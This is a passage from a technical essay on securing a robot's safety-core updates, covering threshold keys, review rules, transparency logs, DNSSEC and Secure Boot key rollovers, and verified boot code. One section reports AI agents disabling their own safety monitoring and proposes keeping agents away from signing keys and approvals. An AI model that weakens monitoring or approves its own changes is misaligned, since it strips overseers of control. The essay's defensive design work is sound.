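Holders can also lose their keys. The maker can't approve anything once fewer than k keys remain, which happens when holders have lost at least n − k + 1 of them. Raising k therefore makes theft less dangerous and loss more so. If each of the five keys also has a 5% chance of loss, the risks are:

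| Signatures required | Thief can approve a change | Maker can no longer approve one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

A threshold of three looks best only because the table gives theft and loss the same probability. If each key has a 10% chance of loss, the maker's risk of lockout rises to 0.86%. The maker of a few hundred robots might still prefer a threshold of four, since it could send technicians to end a lockout.

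These figures also need a time period. If 5% is the yearly risk and nobody notices the thefts, each key has a 22.6% chance of having been stolen within five years, and the chance that a thief holds at least three reaches 8%. If the maker replaces all five keys every year and the robots stop trusting the old ones, the five-year risk falls to about 0.6%. Regular replacement can therefore reduce the risk more than adding another key.

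The weakest assumption is that the keys are compromised independently. Suppose one person holds two of the five keys, perhaps while the maker looks for a new holder. A thief who robs that person needs only one more key, and the overall risk rises from 0.12% to about 0.7%. If all five people use the same model of security device, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it exposes every key, the risk is at least 1% even if the robot requires all five signatures. An administrator who can access all the holders' computers creates the same problem. The maker should ask which single theft, fault or employee could expose several keys, and spread the keys accordingly.

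### Two people for every change

Software companies often use a simpler rule that requires someone other than the author to approve a change before it joins the main code. A second rule may prevent the person who prepares a release from sending it to devices alone. These rules protect against one careless or dishonest employee, and against a thief who has taken over one employee's account.

A two-person rule is easy to weaken by accident. If an author can edit the code after the reviewer approves it, the approval means little, so each approval should apply to the hash of one exact version. Administrators may also be able to bypass the rule in an emergency, and one person may control two accounts.

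Reviewers miss faults too. In a 2013 experiment, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more effective. In the same year, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft. Developers there said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews dealt with defects less than they expected and did more to spread knowledge and suggest alternatives. Careful readers also missed the two minor bugs in Milawa's kernel.

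It is harder to measure how often reviewers approve a change without reading it, because a careless approval leaves the same record as a careful one. The robot's maker could test this by occasionally planting a fault, such as a 0.3 m limit in place of 3 m, in a release that the update system will never send out. If the reviewers approve it, the maker learns that their review missed the fault, which a count of signatures would not show.

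A second reviewer helps less than if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, because both are likely to overlook the same subtle fault, and the second may relax after seeing the first one's approval. With independent mistakes, two reviewers who each miss a given fault half the time would both miss it a quarter of the time. A two-person rule also assumes that the approver is honest, but in the xz attack the attacker had become a maintainer.

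### Public logs

A transparency log lets outsiders see what the approvers have signed. Its operator must be able to prove efficiently that a release is in the log and that nobody has altered or removed earlier entries. Most logs do this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left.

Take a log of four releases with hashes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and let H be the hash function. The operator computes:

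- a = H(h₁, h₂)
- b = H(h₃, h₄)
- R₄ = H(a, b), the root of the tree, which the operator signs.

To prove that release 3 is in the log, the operator sends the robot h₄ and a, which form an **inclusion proof**. The robot computes h₃ from the file it received, combines it with h₄ to get b, then combines a and b and compares the result with the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million releases has about 20 hashes.

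Now suppose the log grows to six releases. The operator computes c = H(h₅, h₆) and signs a new root, R₆ = H(R₄, c). A robot that has stored R₄ needs only c to check that the new log begins with the same four releases, because changing or deleting any of them would have changed R₄. Here c is the **consistency proof**; proofs between other log sizes can need a few more hashes.

Neither proof stops a dishonest operator from keeping two logs, one shown only to the robot that contains a malicious core and a public one that omits it. Each log would be consistent with its own past. The usual defence is to have independent **witnesses**, each of which stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between them. The robot accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it, and members of the public who monitor the log apply the same rule.

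With n witnesses and a threshold of k, any two groups of k share at least 2k − n members. If two conflicting histories each get k signatures, the shared members must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness could be enough for both histories to pass. With a threshold of four, it would take three, but updates stop if two witnesses are offline.

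The largest deployed example is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates browsers use to check which public key belongs to a website. Its designers were responding to cases such as the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company, where an intruder issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Chrome and Safari now reject public certificates unless log operators have signed promises to record them. A promise is weaker than an inclusion proof, since a false certificate may work for a while before it appears in a log. But the logs have exposed faults. In 2015, for example, Google found an entry for a google.com certificate that Symantec had issued without permission.

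Sigstore keeps a similar log of signatures on open-source software. Developers can search it for signatures that someone else made in their names. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, has a stricter rule. An iPhone sends data to a server only if the server's hardware attests to the software it is running and that software appears in a public log. Apple could still start a server with unlogged software, but customers' phones would not send it data.

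The robot's maker could apply the same rule to new cores. A thief with the signing keys would then have to publish the malicious core before any robot would install it. Logging a core doesn't show whether it is good or bad, however, so the robots will still install a malicious one if nobody examines its entry. The maker would need to publish the code, specification and proof in a form that outsiders can check against the logged hash, and someone would have to check them.

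A waiting period would give the maker time to spot and block an entry it did not authorize. For example, robots could install a core only after it has been in the log for three days. The maker would also need a way to block the entry that doesn't depend on the stolen keys. But urgent repairs would have to wait too, and attackers could study the published repair to learn what flaw the robots still have.

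### Replacing the internet's root key

The best-documented replacement of a shared root key took place in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Since 2010, a security extension called DNSSEC has let computers check signatures on DNS answers. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, do most of this checking, and every check starts from one public key, the root key-signing key. If a resolver that does these checks doesn't have the current key, it returns errors instead of addresses, and its users can't reach websites by name.

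ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the DNS, uses the root key at ceremonies in secure buildings. IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root, lists about four a year in its schedule, *Root KSK Ceremonies*. In a typical ceremony, staff use the root key to sign the working keys that will sign the root's data for the next three months.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device that holds the key. The officers must come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN, the ICANN affiliate that operates the key, or Verisign, which maintains the root's data. All their smartcards use the PIN 11223344, which the policy publishes, so the protection comes from physical control of the cards. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* requires two keys to open an officer's safe deposit box: the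 officer's own and a guard key held by the ceremony administrator. It also bars the administrator from entering the ceremony room or the safe room alone.

A different group, made up of seven outsiders, holds shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them can rebuild it. Secret sharing usually hides a number in a curve. Five points can determine a curve that four leave open, just as it takes two points to determine a straight line. Every year each holder must prove they still have their share. A higher threshold makes sense here because the shares are for disasters, and losing three of them would not stop the working devices from signing.

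This differs from the robot's threshold of separate signatures because the root key is a single key. Resolvers receive one signature, which doesn't show how many officers took part, so a faulty or malicious signing device could bypass the threshold. A robot that counts signatures made on different devices checks the threshold itself.

ICANN first planned to replace the root key on 11 October 2017. Most resolvers learn about a new key automatically, from a list signed with the old key. A resolver trusts the new key only after seeing it consistently for 30 days, so someone who steals the old key can't introduce another at once. The delay gives a device little protection if the thief controls its entire connection for a month. TUF's root rule has no such delay, but it requires signatures under both the old and the new rules.

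By September 2017, some resolvers had begun to report which keys they trusted, using a protocol finished only that April. Larson announced ICANN's decision to postpone the change in *Root KSK roll delayed* (2017). Of about 12,000 addresses that had sent reports that month, roughly 5% trusted only the old key. Some operators had entered the key by hand, and others might have wrongly believed that automatic updates were working. ICANN could wait because it had no reason to think anyone had stolen the old key.

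The reports then got worse. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) traced many of them to addresses that sent very few other queries. Apart from requests for the root's own data, these addresses most often queried the domains of one company that sold virtual private networks. Its Android app contained a file with only the old root key. After the researchers contacted the company in April 2018, it released new versions of the app and the share of such reports fell. By the middle of the year, the share was back to about 8%, and ICANN decided to go ahead.

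The change took place on 11 October 2018. Of 35,719 resolvers that Müller and colleagues observed, 970 that had been checking signatures correctly began to fail within the next 56 hours, and 747 stopped checking. More than 60% of those with the clearest signs of trouble recovered within an hour. The Irish internet provider Eir had a well-publicized outage, which the researchers attribute to failed signature checks. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption, which seems a fair description for ordinary users. The worst-case estimate before the change was that up to 13% of internet users would be unable to look up names.

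When ICANN revoked the old key in January 2019, everyone involved expected the step to pass unnoticed. But by March, Verisign's root servers were receiving about 1.15 billion requests a day for the root's keys, 75 times the level before the change, according to Verisign's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019).

ICANN meant to replace the root zone's key-signing key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted the key ceremonies. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), ICANN then generated a new key in 2023 but had to abandon it because the manufacturer's support for the devices that held it would end too soon. ICANN moved to another vendor's devices and generated another key in 2024. After that key had been published for about 500 days, more than 95% of the resolvers that sent reports trusted it.

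The second change went ahead as planned on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the switch was complete. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was assessing them. It plans to revoke the previous key on 11 January 2027.

About 3.5% of reporting resolvers still listed the original 2010 key in July 2026, seven years after its revocation. ICANN deleted the secret key from its devices in 2019, so this would be alarming only if copies survived elsewhere.

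Engineers disagree about how often to change the root key. Arends (2017), in *Root KSK Roll Frequency Discussion*, sets out the case for frequent changes, which is that systems work only if people exercise them and that each change exposes bugs. The objection is that operators may tire of the trouble and turn DNSSEC off. The robot's maker has less reason to worry about that, since it controls the software on every robot. Before retiring an old root key, it can also have each robot report which root keys it trusts, and it should check that old test units or simulators aren't distorting the count.

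### When an AI agent requests the change

An AI system that rewrites the robot's planner may find that the core's speed limit slows deliveries and propose a new core. This is fine if other people or systems decide whether to accept it. The danger is an agent with enough access to make the change itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

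Whoever requests a change to the core must not be able to approve it. The DNS root has a version of this separation. Verisign supplies the working keys, ICANN's affiliate signs them, and the officers who unlock the signing key belong to neither. For the robot, the agent can write and submit the code and the proof, but it should have no access to signing keys, the list of approvers or the system that counts approvals. A manager's instruction to speed up deliveries does not count as an approval. An approval should name the hash of one exact core, and the approver should give it only after that core exists.

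A second copy of the same AI model is a poor approver. It may share the first copy's mistakes, and if the first agent can start the second and write its instructions, the second's approval is not independent. A different model would be better, but its approval should not replace a person's when the change affects the specification, the proof checker or the keys.

Agents can also submit far more requests than people can read. Even a reviewer who rarely errs will probably approve an unsafe change if an agent keeps submitting them. The maker can limit how many changes to the core an agent may submit, and investigate the agent after repeated rejections instead of inviting it to try again.

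## Boot chains and the replacement of their root keys

Rules about who may approve a new core protect people only while the robot runs the software that enforces them. An intruder who replaces that software with a version that skips the signature check can install a new core without keys or approval. The robot therefore has to check its own software every time it starts, and the code that does the first check has not been checked by anything else.

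### Each stage checks the next

Suppose the robot starts in three stages: a boot loader, an operating system and the safety core. Under secure boot, code built into the processor checks the boot loader's signature against a public key in the hardware, and runs the boot loader only if the signature is valid. The boot loader then does the same for the operating system, which does the same for the core. The built-in code and its key are the robot's root of trust.

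Every stage of the boot chain relies on all the earlier ones. A flawed boot loader could start an operating system that ignores the core's commands to brake, and a proof about the core's own code would not rule that out. The whole chain therefore belongs to the core's trusted computing base.

Secure boot blocks software with the wrong signature, but it doesn't record which version ran. Measured boot does. Before each stage runs the next, it computes the next stage's hash, called a measurement, and sends it to a security chip. (On PCs this is usually a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM.) The chip combines the measurement with the value in one of its registers:

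new value = hash(old value joined to the measurement)

The register returns to zero only when the machine restarts, and software has no other way to change it. Malicious code that starts late in the chain can't erase evidence of itself, because an earlier stage measured it before it ran.

A toy hash makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Write the old value and the measurement side by side as one number, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. If the three stages have measurements 41, 27 and 58, the register changes like this:

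| Stage | Joined number | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 0041 | 41 |
| Operating system | 4127 | 53 |
| Safety core | 5358 | 23 |

Now the maker fixes a bug in the operating system, which changes the operating system's measurement from 27 to 30. The second value becomes 56 and the third becomes 32, even though the core has not changed. Choosing a measurement that brings the register back to 23 would be easy with remainders but is infeasible with a real hash.

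A server can use the register to check a robot through a procedure called remote attestation. The server sends the robot a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register's value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The server verifies the signature and compares the value with a list of approved ones. Because the number is new each time, the robot can't replay an answer from before it was compromised. The server still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the code that made the first measurement. Attestation also covers only what the robot loaded, so an intruder who takes over the operating system later leaves the register unchanged.

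### When a good update locks away a secret

The chip can also seal a secret, releasing it only while the register holds a chosen value. The robot's motors might accept only commands that carry a code computed with a secret key, and the maker could seal that key to the value 23. A robot that starts with altered software then can't drive, but neither can a robot with the maker's own operating-system fix, because its register ends at 32 instead of 23.

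One remedy is to calculate the new value before restarting and seal a second copy of the key to it. This fails if anything else in the chain changes at the same time, such as a setting a technician alters during the restart.

A signed policy lets the maker approve software releases that did not exist when it sealed the motor key. The maker seals the motor key to a public key instead of a fixed register value, then signs the expected value for each new release. The chip unseals the motor key whenever the register matches a value with a valid signature. However, whoever holds the signing key can approve any software. Old signed values also stay valid, so the policy needs a rollback counter.

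Windows PCs often seal the BitLocker disk encryption key to a register that records the secure boot keys and lists instead of the hash of every program. An ordinary update signed under the same certificate doesn't change this register, but changing the certificates does. *Microsoft Secure Boot certificates expire 2026*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, warns that such a change can make a PC require its BitLocker recovery key, and that most organizations have not tested this.

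### Who controls a PC's boot keys

PC firmware, the built-in software that runs before Windows or Linux, follows a standard called UEFI. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes its hierarchy of keys and lists:

| Item | What it controls | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | The key exchange keys | Its holder, usually the PC's manufacturer |
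| Key exchange keys | The two lists below | The holder of the platform key |
| Allowed list (DB) | Which signers and programs the firmware accepts | The holder of any key exchange key, normally Microsoft or the manufacturer |
| Revoked list (DBX) | Which signers and programs it refuses, even if the allowed list covers them | The holder of any key exchange key; Microsoft supplies the updates |

On many PCs, a person at the keyboard can also change these settings through the firmware's menu.

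Microsoft's keys were awkward to replace because they sat in the middle of this hierarchy. Microsoft could use its old key exchange key to add new signers to the allowed list, but it couldn't replace that key without the holder of the platform key, so each manufacturer had to sign the new one for its own machines. Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026) explains that the replacement usually fails when no signed copy exists for a device's platform key, which is common on some virtual machines. Such a device may already accept new boot software but be unable to receive new revocations.

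### Replacing the 2011 certificates

A certificate packages a public key with its owner's name and an expiry date. Windows PCs had carried the same Microsoft certificates since Secure Boot, the UEFI version of secure boot, arrived with Windows 8. All of them expired in 2026:

| 2011 certificate | Expired | What it signed | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | 24 June | Changes to the allowed and revoked lists | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
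| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June | Other companies' boot loaders, and firmware on add-in cards | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 for boot loaders; Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 for cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October | The Windows boot loader | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

Splitting the second certificate lets an owner trust a graphics card's firmware without trusting every boot loader that Microsoft has signed for other companies.

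Microsoft called this the first global large-scale certificate update to Secure Boot. According to its *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026), many PCs built since 2024, and almost all those shipped in 2025, already had the new certificates. Other companies needed boot software that would start on both old and new machines. Pratishtha (2025), of Microsoft, announced that from 20 October 2025 the company would return two signed copies of each program it approved, one for each generation of certificates. Installers then had to detect which certificates a PC had and choose the matching copy.

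A PC's firmware must have the new Windows certificate in its allowed list before Windows installs a boot loader with only the new signature. Otherwise, the firmware won't start the boot loader. Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates* describes a task that runs every 12 hours on targeted PCs and adds the certificate first. Windows Latest describes how an owner could still cause this failure. With Secure Boot off, Windows can install the new boot loader but can't update the firmware's certificates. If the owner later turns Secure Boot on, the PC won't start until someone repairs it by hand.

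Microsoft rolled out the certificates in phases, sorting PCs by their hardware and firmware. It sent them automatically to PCs in its "high confidence" group, and kept other PCs under observation or paused their rollout because it had detected a firmware problem. The June 2026 update greatly enlarged the high-confidence group. Differences in firmware still caused problems. HP's updates of April 2026 left some business laptops and workstations unable to start or stuck asking for BitLocker recovery keys when they tried to apply the certificates. Collins (2026) reported in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* that Microsoft had stopped another update from reaching some Windows 11 PCs in July after it failed on certain devices.

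Microsoft said the main obstacle was faulty firmware for which the manufacturer offers no fix. Windows Update doesn't deliver the certificates to PCs running unsupported versions of Windows, including Windows 10 PCs not enrolled in extended updates. A virtual machine has its own copies of the keys and lists, so updating its host computer is not enough. Eclypsium says Dell's 12th- and 13th-generation PowerEdge servers won't get new firmware, although Windows may still be able to install the certificates on them.

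### Why old PCs still start

Digital Matters' *The 2011 Secure Boot Certificates Have Expired* (2026) found in November that devices without the new certificates still started and took ordinary Windows updates. Secure Boot does not reject a program just because the certificate behind its signature has expired. The old certificate remains on the allowed list, so the firmware still accepts everything Microsoft signed with it. A PC with a wrong clock can therefore still start, which avoids a problem with TUF's expiry dates.

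Old devices can't accept the next repair to the boot software. Microsoft stopped signing with the last 2011 certificate on 19 October, so later boot loaders carry only the new signature, which these devices don't recognize. They must keep the last version they can accept, with no further security fixes for it. They also can't receive new entries for their revoked lists, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). Digital Matters reports that future major releases of Windows won't install on these devices, whereas Microsoft had earlier warned only that newer systems might fail to load.

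Microsoft told customers that devices could still install the new certificates after the June deadline, and Windows Latest explains that the update files Microsoft had already signed keep working. Someone who finds a forgotten PC in December 2026 can therefore still repair it if its firmware accepts the certificates. Eclypsium calls a device that missed the deadline permanently exposed unless its manufacturer supplies new firmware, which seems too strong. The exposure is permanent only where the firmware can't accept the certificates and nobody will fix it.

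After a long delay, a PC could also lose its usual way of getting the boot certificates if it misses a change to the certificates it uses to recognize the update servers. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) announces that these server-recognition certificates will expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Most devices will get replacements through monthly updates, but administrators will need to do some work for certain versions of Windows.

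The warehouse robots could also keep starting with their installed core after a root key expires, as PCs do. But they should refuse any new core until they have a current root key, because otherwise they might keep trusting a weak key for years.

### Why revocation takes so long

Adding a new certificate does not remove trust in the old one. A PC with all the 2023 certificates normally still accepts old boot loaders, including those with known flaws, unless its revocation list blocks them.

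In 2020, Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a vulnerability in GRUB2, the boot loader that most Linux distributions use. GRUB2 read its settings from an unsigned text file, and an overlong entry in that file could make it run an attacker's code. Most distributions start GRUB2 through shim, a small program signed by Microsoft, so an attacker could install genuine copies of both on a Windows PC. Publishing a repaired GRUB2 did not protect PCs whose firmware still accepted the old one.

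Blocking the old versions by hash took up scarce space. Shim's developers counted 150 program hashes and three certificates in the response to BootHole on ordinary PCs. These took up about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that firmware typically reserves for revocations, so three such incidents would nearly fill that space.

The BlackLotus malware performed a rollback attack on Windows. It replaced the current boot loader with an older, validly signed one, used a flaw in that version to load its own drivers, and turned off BitLocker. In May 2023 Microsoft fixed the flaw, but administrators had to start the revocation of old boot loaders themselves.

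Microsoft had reason to hesitate, because a rescue disk, a backup or a server that starts PCs over the network may contain an old boot loader. After the revocation, a PC will not start from any of these old copies, and its owner may discover this only when they need the rescue disk. To prevent this, the owner has to update every copy first, and nobody outside the organization knows where they all are.

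The same difficulty has kept the 2011 certificates in place. In March, Microsoft (2026) told customers that it did not intend to revoke them, because doing so would serve no purpose and cause "widespread issues". The risk of widespread issues is a convincing reason, but the claim that revocation would serve no purpose is hard to accept after BlackLotus, since revoking the old Windows certificate would block, in one step, every vulnerable boot loader signed under it. Microsoft does let organizations revoke that certificate themselves after they have updated all their boot media.

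Old signed bootloaders can stay dangerous for years. Harper reported in July 2026 that outdated versions of shim had made Secure Boot ineffective for more than a decade (*Forgotten Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years*). TechSpot counted 11 signed copies that PCs still accepted (*Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight*, 2026).

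A stolen platform key is worse, because the revoked list sits below it in the hierarchy. According to Eclypsium, more than 813 device models from several manufacturers shipped with test platform keys marked "DO NOT TRUST", and a secret key later appeared on GitHub. Anyone with the secret key for a machine can authorize a new key exchange key, then use it to add malicious software to the allowed list. They can also rewrite the revoked list, so adding the malicious program's hash to it isn't enough, and the manufacturer has to replace the platform key.

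### Blocking whole generations

After BootHole, developers created Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT) to save space on the revocation list. Each boot program carries the names and generation numbers of its components, and each PC stores a list of components with the minimum generation allowed for each. When developers fix a serious flaw, they raise the component's generation number and later raise the minimum stored on PCs.

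Suppose three Linux distributors have each shipped ten versions of GRUB2 with the same flaw. Blocking these by hash takes 30 entries. If every flawed version belongs to generation 2 or earlier, one entry requiring generation 3 blocks them all, including any that a hash list would have missed. Distributors also have their own generation numbers, so a mistake in one distributor's version doesn't force the others to release new ones.

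This works like a rollback counter for each component, but only if the program doing the checking, usually shim, supports SBAT. A shim from before SBAT does not check the numbers, so PCs still have to block it by hash or certificate.

SBAT doesn't solve the problem of old media either. A Windows update in August 2024 raised the minimum generation and stopped Linux from starting on some PCs that had both systems. Microsoft had tried to exclude such PCs, but its test missed some of them. A technician's old repair disk could likewise fail to start on a robot, so the robot's maker should update the disks before raising the minimum on any robot.

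### Keys that nobody can change

Microsoft could replace its certificates because PCs keep their keys and lists in updatable firmware storage. Eclypsium points out that a new motherboard or a reset of the firmware's settings can undo the replacement by bringing back the factory lists. If those lists contain only the 2011 certificates, a PC with a newly signed boot loader may no longer start. Eclypsium therefore advises organizations to install the manufacturer's firmware update first, so that the new certificates become part of the factory settings.

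Other devices put the root where software cannot rewrite it. Read-only memory holds code that the chip's maker fixes during manufacture. Fuses are tiny switches that a device can set once but never reset, and a manufacturer can use them to record the hash of its public key. An intruder can't replace that key, and a flat battery can't erase it, but the device's owner can't freely change it either. Some chips hold the hashes of four keys and let the maker revoke three, so, like an agent descending the tower of theories, they have only a fixed number of replacements.

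Read-only code can't be repaired after the chip is made. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the first code that runs in iPhones from the 4S to the X, which use Apple's A5 to A11 chips. An attacker could make that code run a program without a valid signature by sending unexpected requests over a USB cable while the phone was in a recovery mode. Apple corrected the flaw in later chips but could not patch it in phones it had already sold.

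The attack required physical access to the phone, and its effect ended at a restart unless the attack was repeated. By itself it did not reveal the owner's passcode, which a separate security processor helps protect. These limits would protect a warehouse robot less than a phone in someone's pocket, because the robot may stand unattended overnight and then run for weeks without restarting. An intruder with a cable could therefore do more harm before a restart restored the genuine core.

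The robot's maker could limit the permanent part to a very small amount of read-only code that only checks and starts an updatable boot loader. Keys for later stages could then stay in replaceable storage, and less code would be impossible to fix. Engineers can also formally verify the permanent code before they manufacture the chip.

### What a fleet record leaves out

The change to the 2023 certificates is good evidence that a company can replace shared boot keys across a large and varied fleet while the machines stay in use. Microsoft had advantages a smaller maker may lack, including manufacturers willing to sign its new key and millions of similar PCs on which to detect faults. The old keys were also still safe, so Microsoft could run both generations together for a long time, which it could not have counted on if the old keys had been stolen.

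Success rates from this record need careful interpretation because the devices that are easiest to count are also the easiest to update. Microsoft's engineers expected the vast majority of systems with available diagnostic data to reach the high-confidence group in June. This forecast covers only devices that report back, and a device in that group is expected to update successfully but may not have done so yet. Microsoft also treats PCs with Secure Boot turned off as outside the scope of the change. In April, Microsoft (2026) introduced a security report that sorts an organization's devices into exposed, compliant and not applicable. A manager who looks only at the exposed group could overlook a machine with Secure Boot turned off.

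Suppose the robot's maker has sold 400 robots. Of the 300 that report their root keys, 294, or 98%, have the new one. The true rate across all 400 is between 73.5%, if none of the other 100 have it, and 98.5%, if all of them do. Those 100 are probably less likely to have it than the robots that report, since a robot in storage, or one whose connection an attacker has cut, neither reports nor updates.

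A device can also misreport its own state. In October 2025, Eclypsium found that more than 200,000 Framework laptops and desktops had shipped with a signed diagnostic program that could write directly to memory. An attacker could use it to switch off signature checks during start-up while Windows continued to report that Secure Boot was on. Measured boot would at least have recorded that the diagnostic program ran, though someone would have had to compare the register with the expected value to notice. The robot's maker should therefore rely on attestation instead of a status message, and check the responses against its list of every robot sold.

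## Boot and update code that has been formally verified

A robot that attests to its software, or refuses a core without a valid signature, depends on the code that does the measuring and checking. Several projects have verified such code or the protocols around it. A "verified update" can mean any of three things, and each needs its own theorem:

- **Authorization.** The robot installs only code that the right keyholders approved.
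- **Completion.** An installation either finishes or leaves the old version working, even if the power fails halfway.
- **Safety.** The new code meets its specification.

Authorization, completion and safety do not imply one another. A robot that rejects every update satisfies authorization and completion. A properly signed core with the mistaken 0.3 m rule can satisfy both and still be unsafe, while a safe core might come from a thief. Because authorization and completion are properties of the updater, engineers can prove them once and rely on them until the updater changes, but they must prove safety for every release because it depends on the new core.

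### Small chips that block or report changes

De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2022), in *CASU*, come close to proving authorization for chips with only a few kilobytes of memory. A small circuit beside the processor restarts the chip in two cases:

- something changes the protected memory, which holds the approved program, while the built-in updater isn't running;
- the processor tries to run an instruction that belongs to neither the approved program nor the updater.

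The team used a model checker, a tool that explores every state a finite design can reach, to confirm that the circuit enforces both rules. CASU needed 95 more lines of hardware description than VRASED, the verified attestation design in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018). Checking the combined design took 0.9 seconds.

The updater itself is about 140 lines of C in read-only memory. An update goes through four steps:

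1. The running program downloads the new version into free memory and leaves the old one in place.
2. The updater checks that the version number has gone up. It also checks an authentication code, a value computed from the new version and a secret key that the chip shares with the maker's server.
3. The updater sets a flag, points the chip at the new version and prepares a receipt for the server.
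4. It clears the flag and starts the new version.

If the chip restarts before the flag is set, it runs the old version. If it restarts afterwards, the updater reads the flag and repeats step 3. This argument that the update will complete is convincing, but the team made it in prose and did not check it formally. They model-checked only the circuit, so authorization also depends on unverified C code that compares version numbers and authentication codes.

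CASU does not return to the old version if the new one starts and then malfunctions. The approved program also contains the code that downloads updates, so a signed release with a faulty download routine could permanently block remote updates. De Oliveira Nunes and co-authors exclude physical attacks, including reprogramming the chip through a cable. *PA-Boot* (2022) addresses a different physical attack, the replacement of a processor in a multiprocessor machine. Its protocol detects the replacement during start-up, and the proof contains 306 lemmas and theorems.

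PURE, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, lets a server confirm that a device has installed an update. As Tsudik (2019) explains in *Obtaining Provably Secure Services from Formally Verified Remote Attestation*, the server sends the new software and a fresh random number. Untrusted code on the device installs the software, then VRASED computes an authentication code over the random number and the memory where the software should be. The server computes the expected authentication code from the random number and its own copy of the software, then compares the two.

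The proof shows by reduction that anyone who could fake an update could also defeat VRASED's attestation, which the researchers had already proved secure. PURE therefore needed no new hardware for this service. But PURE doesn't stop the device from installing other software. It would help the robot's maker count the robots that have the new core, and CASU would help keep other cores out.

### Keeping an identity through a firmware change

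The server also needs to know which robot is answering. DICE, an industry standard for measured boot on cheap devices, derives a robot's keys from a secret built into its chip and from the software it runs. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *DICE*, verified an implementation called DICE*. Read-only code, the DICE engine, starts first and measures the first layer of replaceable software. That layer then derives two keys:

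- first-layer secret = HMAC(chip secret, hash of the first layer)
- identity key = KDF(first-layer secret)
- software key = KDF(first-layer secret, hash of the second layer)

HMAC and KDF are standard functions for deriving one secret from another, and nobody can feasibly run them backwards.

Suppose the robot's safety core is in the second layer. A new core changes the software key but not the identity key. The first layer uses the identity key to sign a certificate that includes the new software key and the new core's hash. The server can then detect that the same robot is running different software.

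Changing the first layer also changes the identity key, so the manufacturer's certificate for the old key no longer applies. Issuing a new certificate may require recalling the device. The first layer is therefore meant to last for the device's lifetime, which is a good reason to verify it before the robot leaves the factory.

The verified engine has 205 lines of C, and the first layer has 5,051. Tao and colleagues proved that both compute the right outputs, make no memory errors and don't reveal secrets through their timing. About two-thirds of the 24,241 lines of specification, code and proof for the first layer deal with the certificate format, because if two different hashes could produce the same certificate, malicious software could pass itself off as the genuine core. Verification did not make the device slower to start or its code larger.

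The main theorem covers how the engine derives the first-layer secret and protects the chip secret. It does not cover the signature check that authorizes the first layer to run. The test device also needed 815 lines of unverified C and 38 of assembly. The proof assumes that one function switches off access to the chip secret, but on the test device that function is empty, and the unverified boot loader has to switch off access instead.

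Engineers who later change verified code must also be able to understand it. In a 2024 talk, Mihalcea asked whether current tools can produce a verified DICE implementation without making it harder to read and maintain.

### Boot code that makes no memory errors

Amazon chose a narrower property that is easier to recheck. In *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers*, Cook, Khazem and colleagues (2020) proved that 783 lines of early boot code are memory safe, meaning they never read or write outside the memory they are allowed to use. Attackers often exploit memory-safety errors to take control of C programs.

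The result holds for every boot configuration, every response from the attached devices and every second-stage program the code might load. This is useful for upgrades, because technicians sometimes unlock a server's configuration to patch it, and a faulty patch can leave it in an unexpected state. The proof assumes that the cryptographic, error-checking and printing routines have no side effects. It also replaces the memory-copying routines with a model and leaves out a loop that flashes lights after a failed start.

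Memory safety doesn't show that the boot code loads the right second stage, so memory-safe boot code could still load a thief's program. But the memory safety check is automatic and takes about ten minutes. According to Tuttle's *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code*, three Amazon teams rerun proofs of this kind on every proposed code change, up to 6,000 a day.

*FVCARE* (2023) extends automated checking to code that repairs a device by rewriting its memory. It checks that the repair code writes to valid locations and keeps the access locks in place. These checks help ensure that a repair completes, but they do not prove that a repair interrupted by a power cut leaves a working version.

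### Flaws in the design of Uptane

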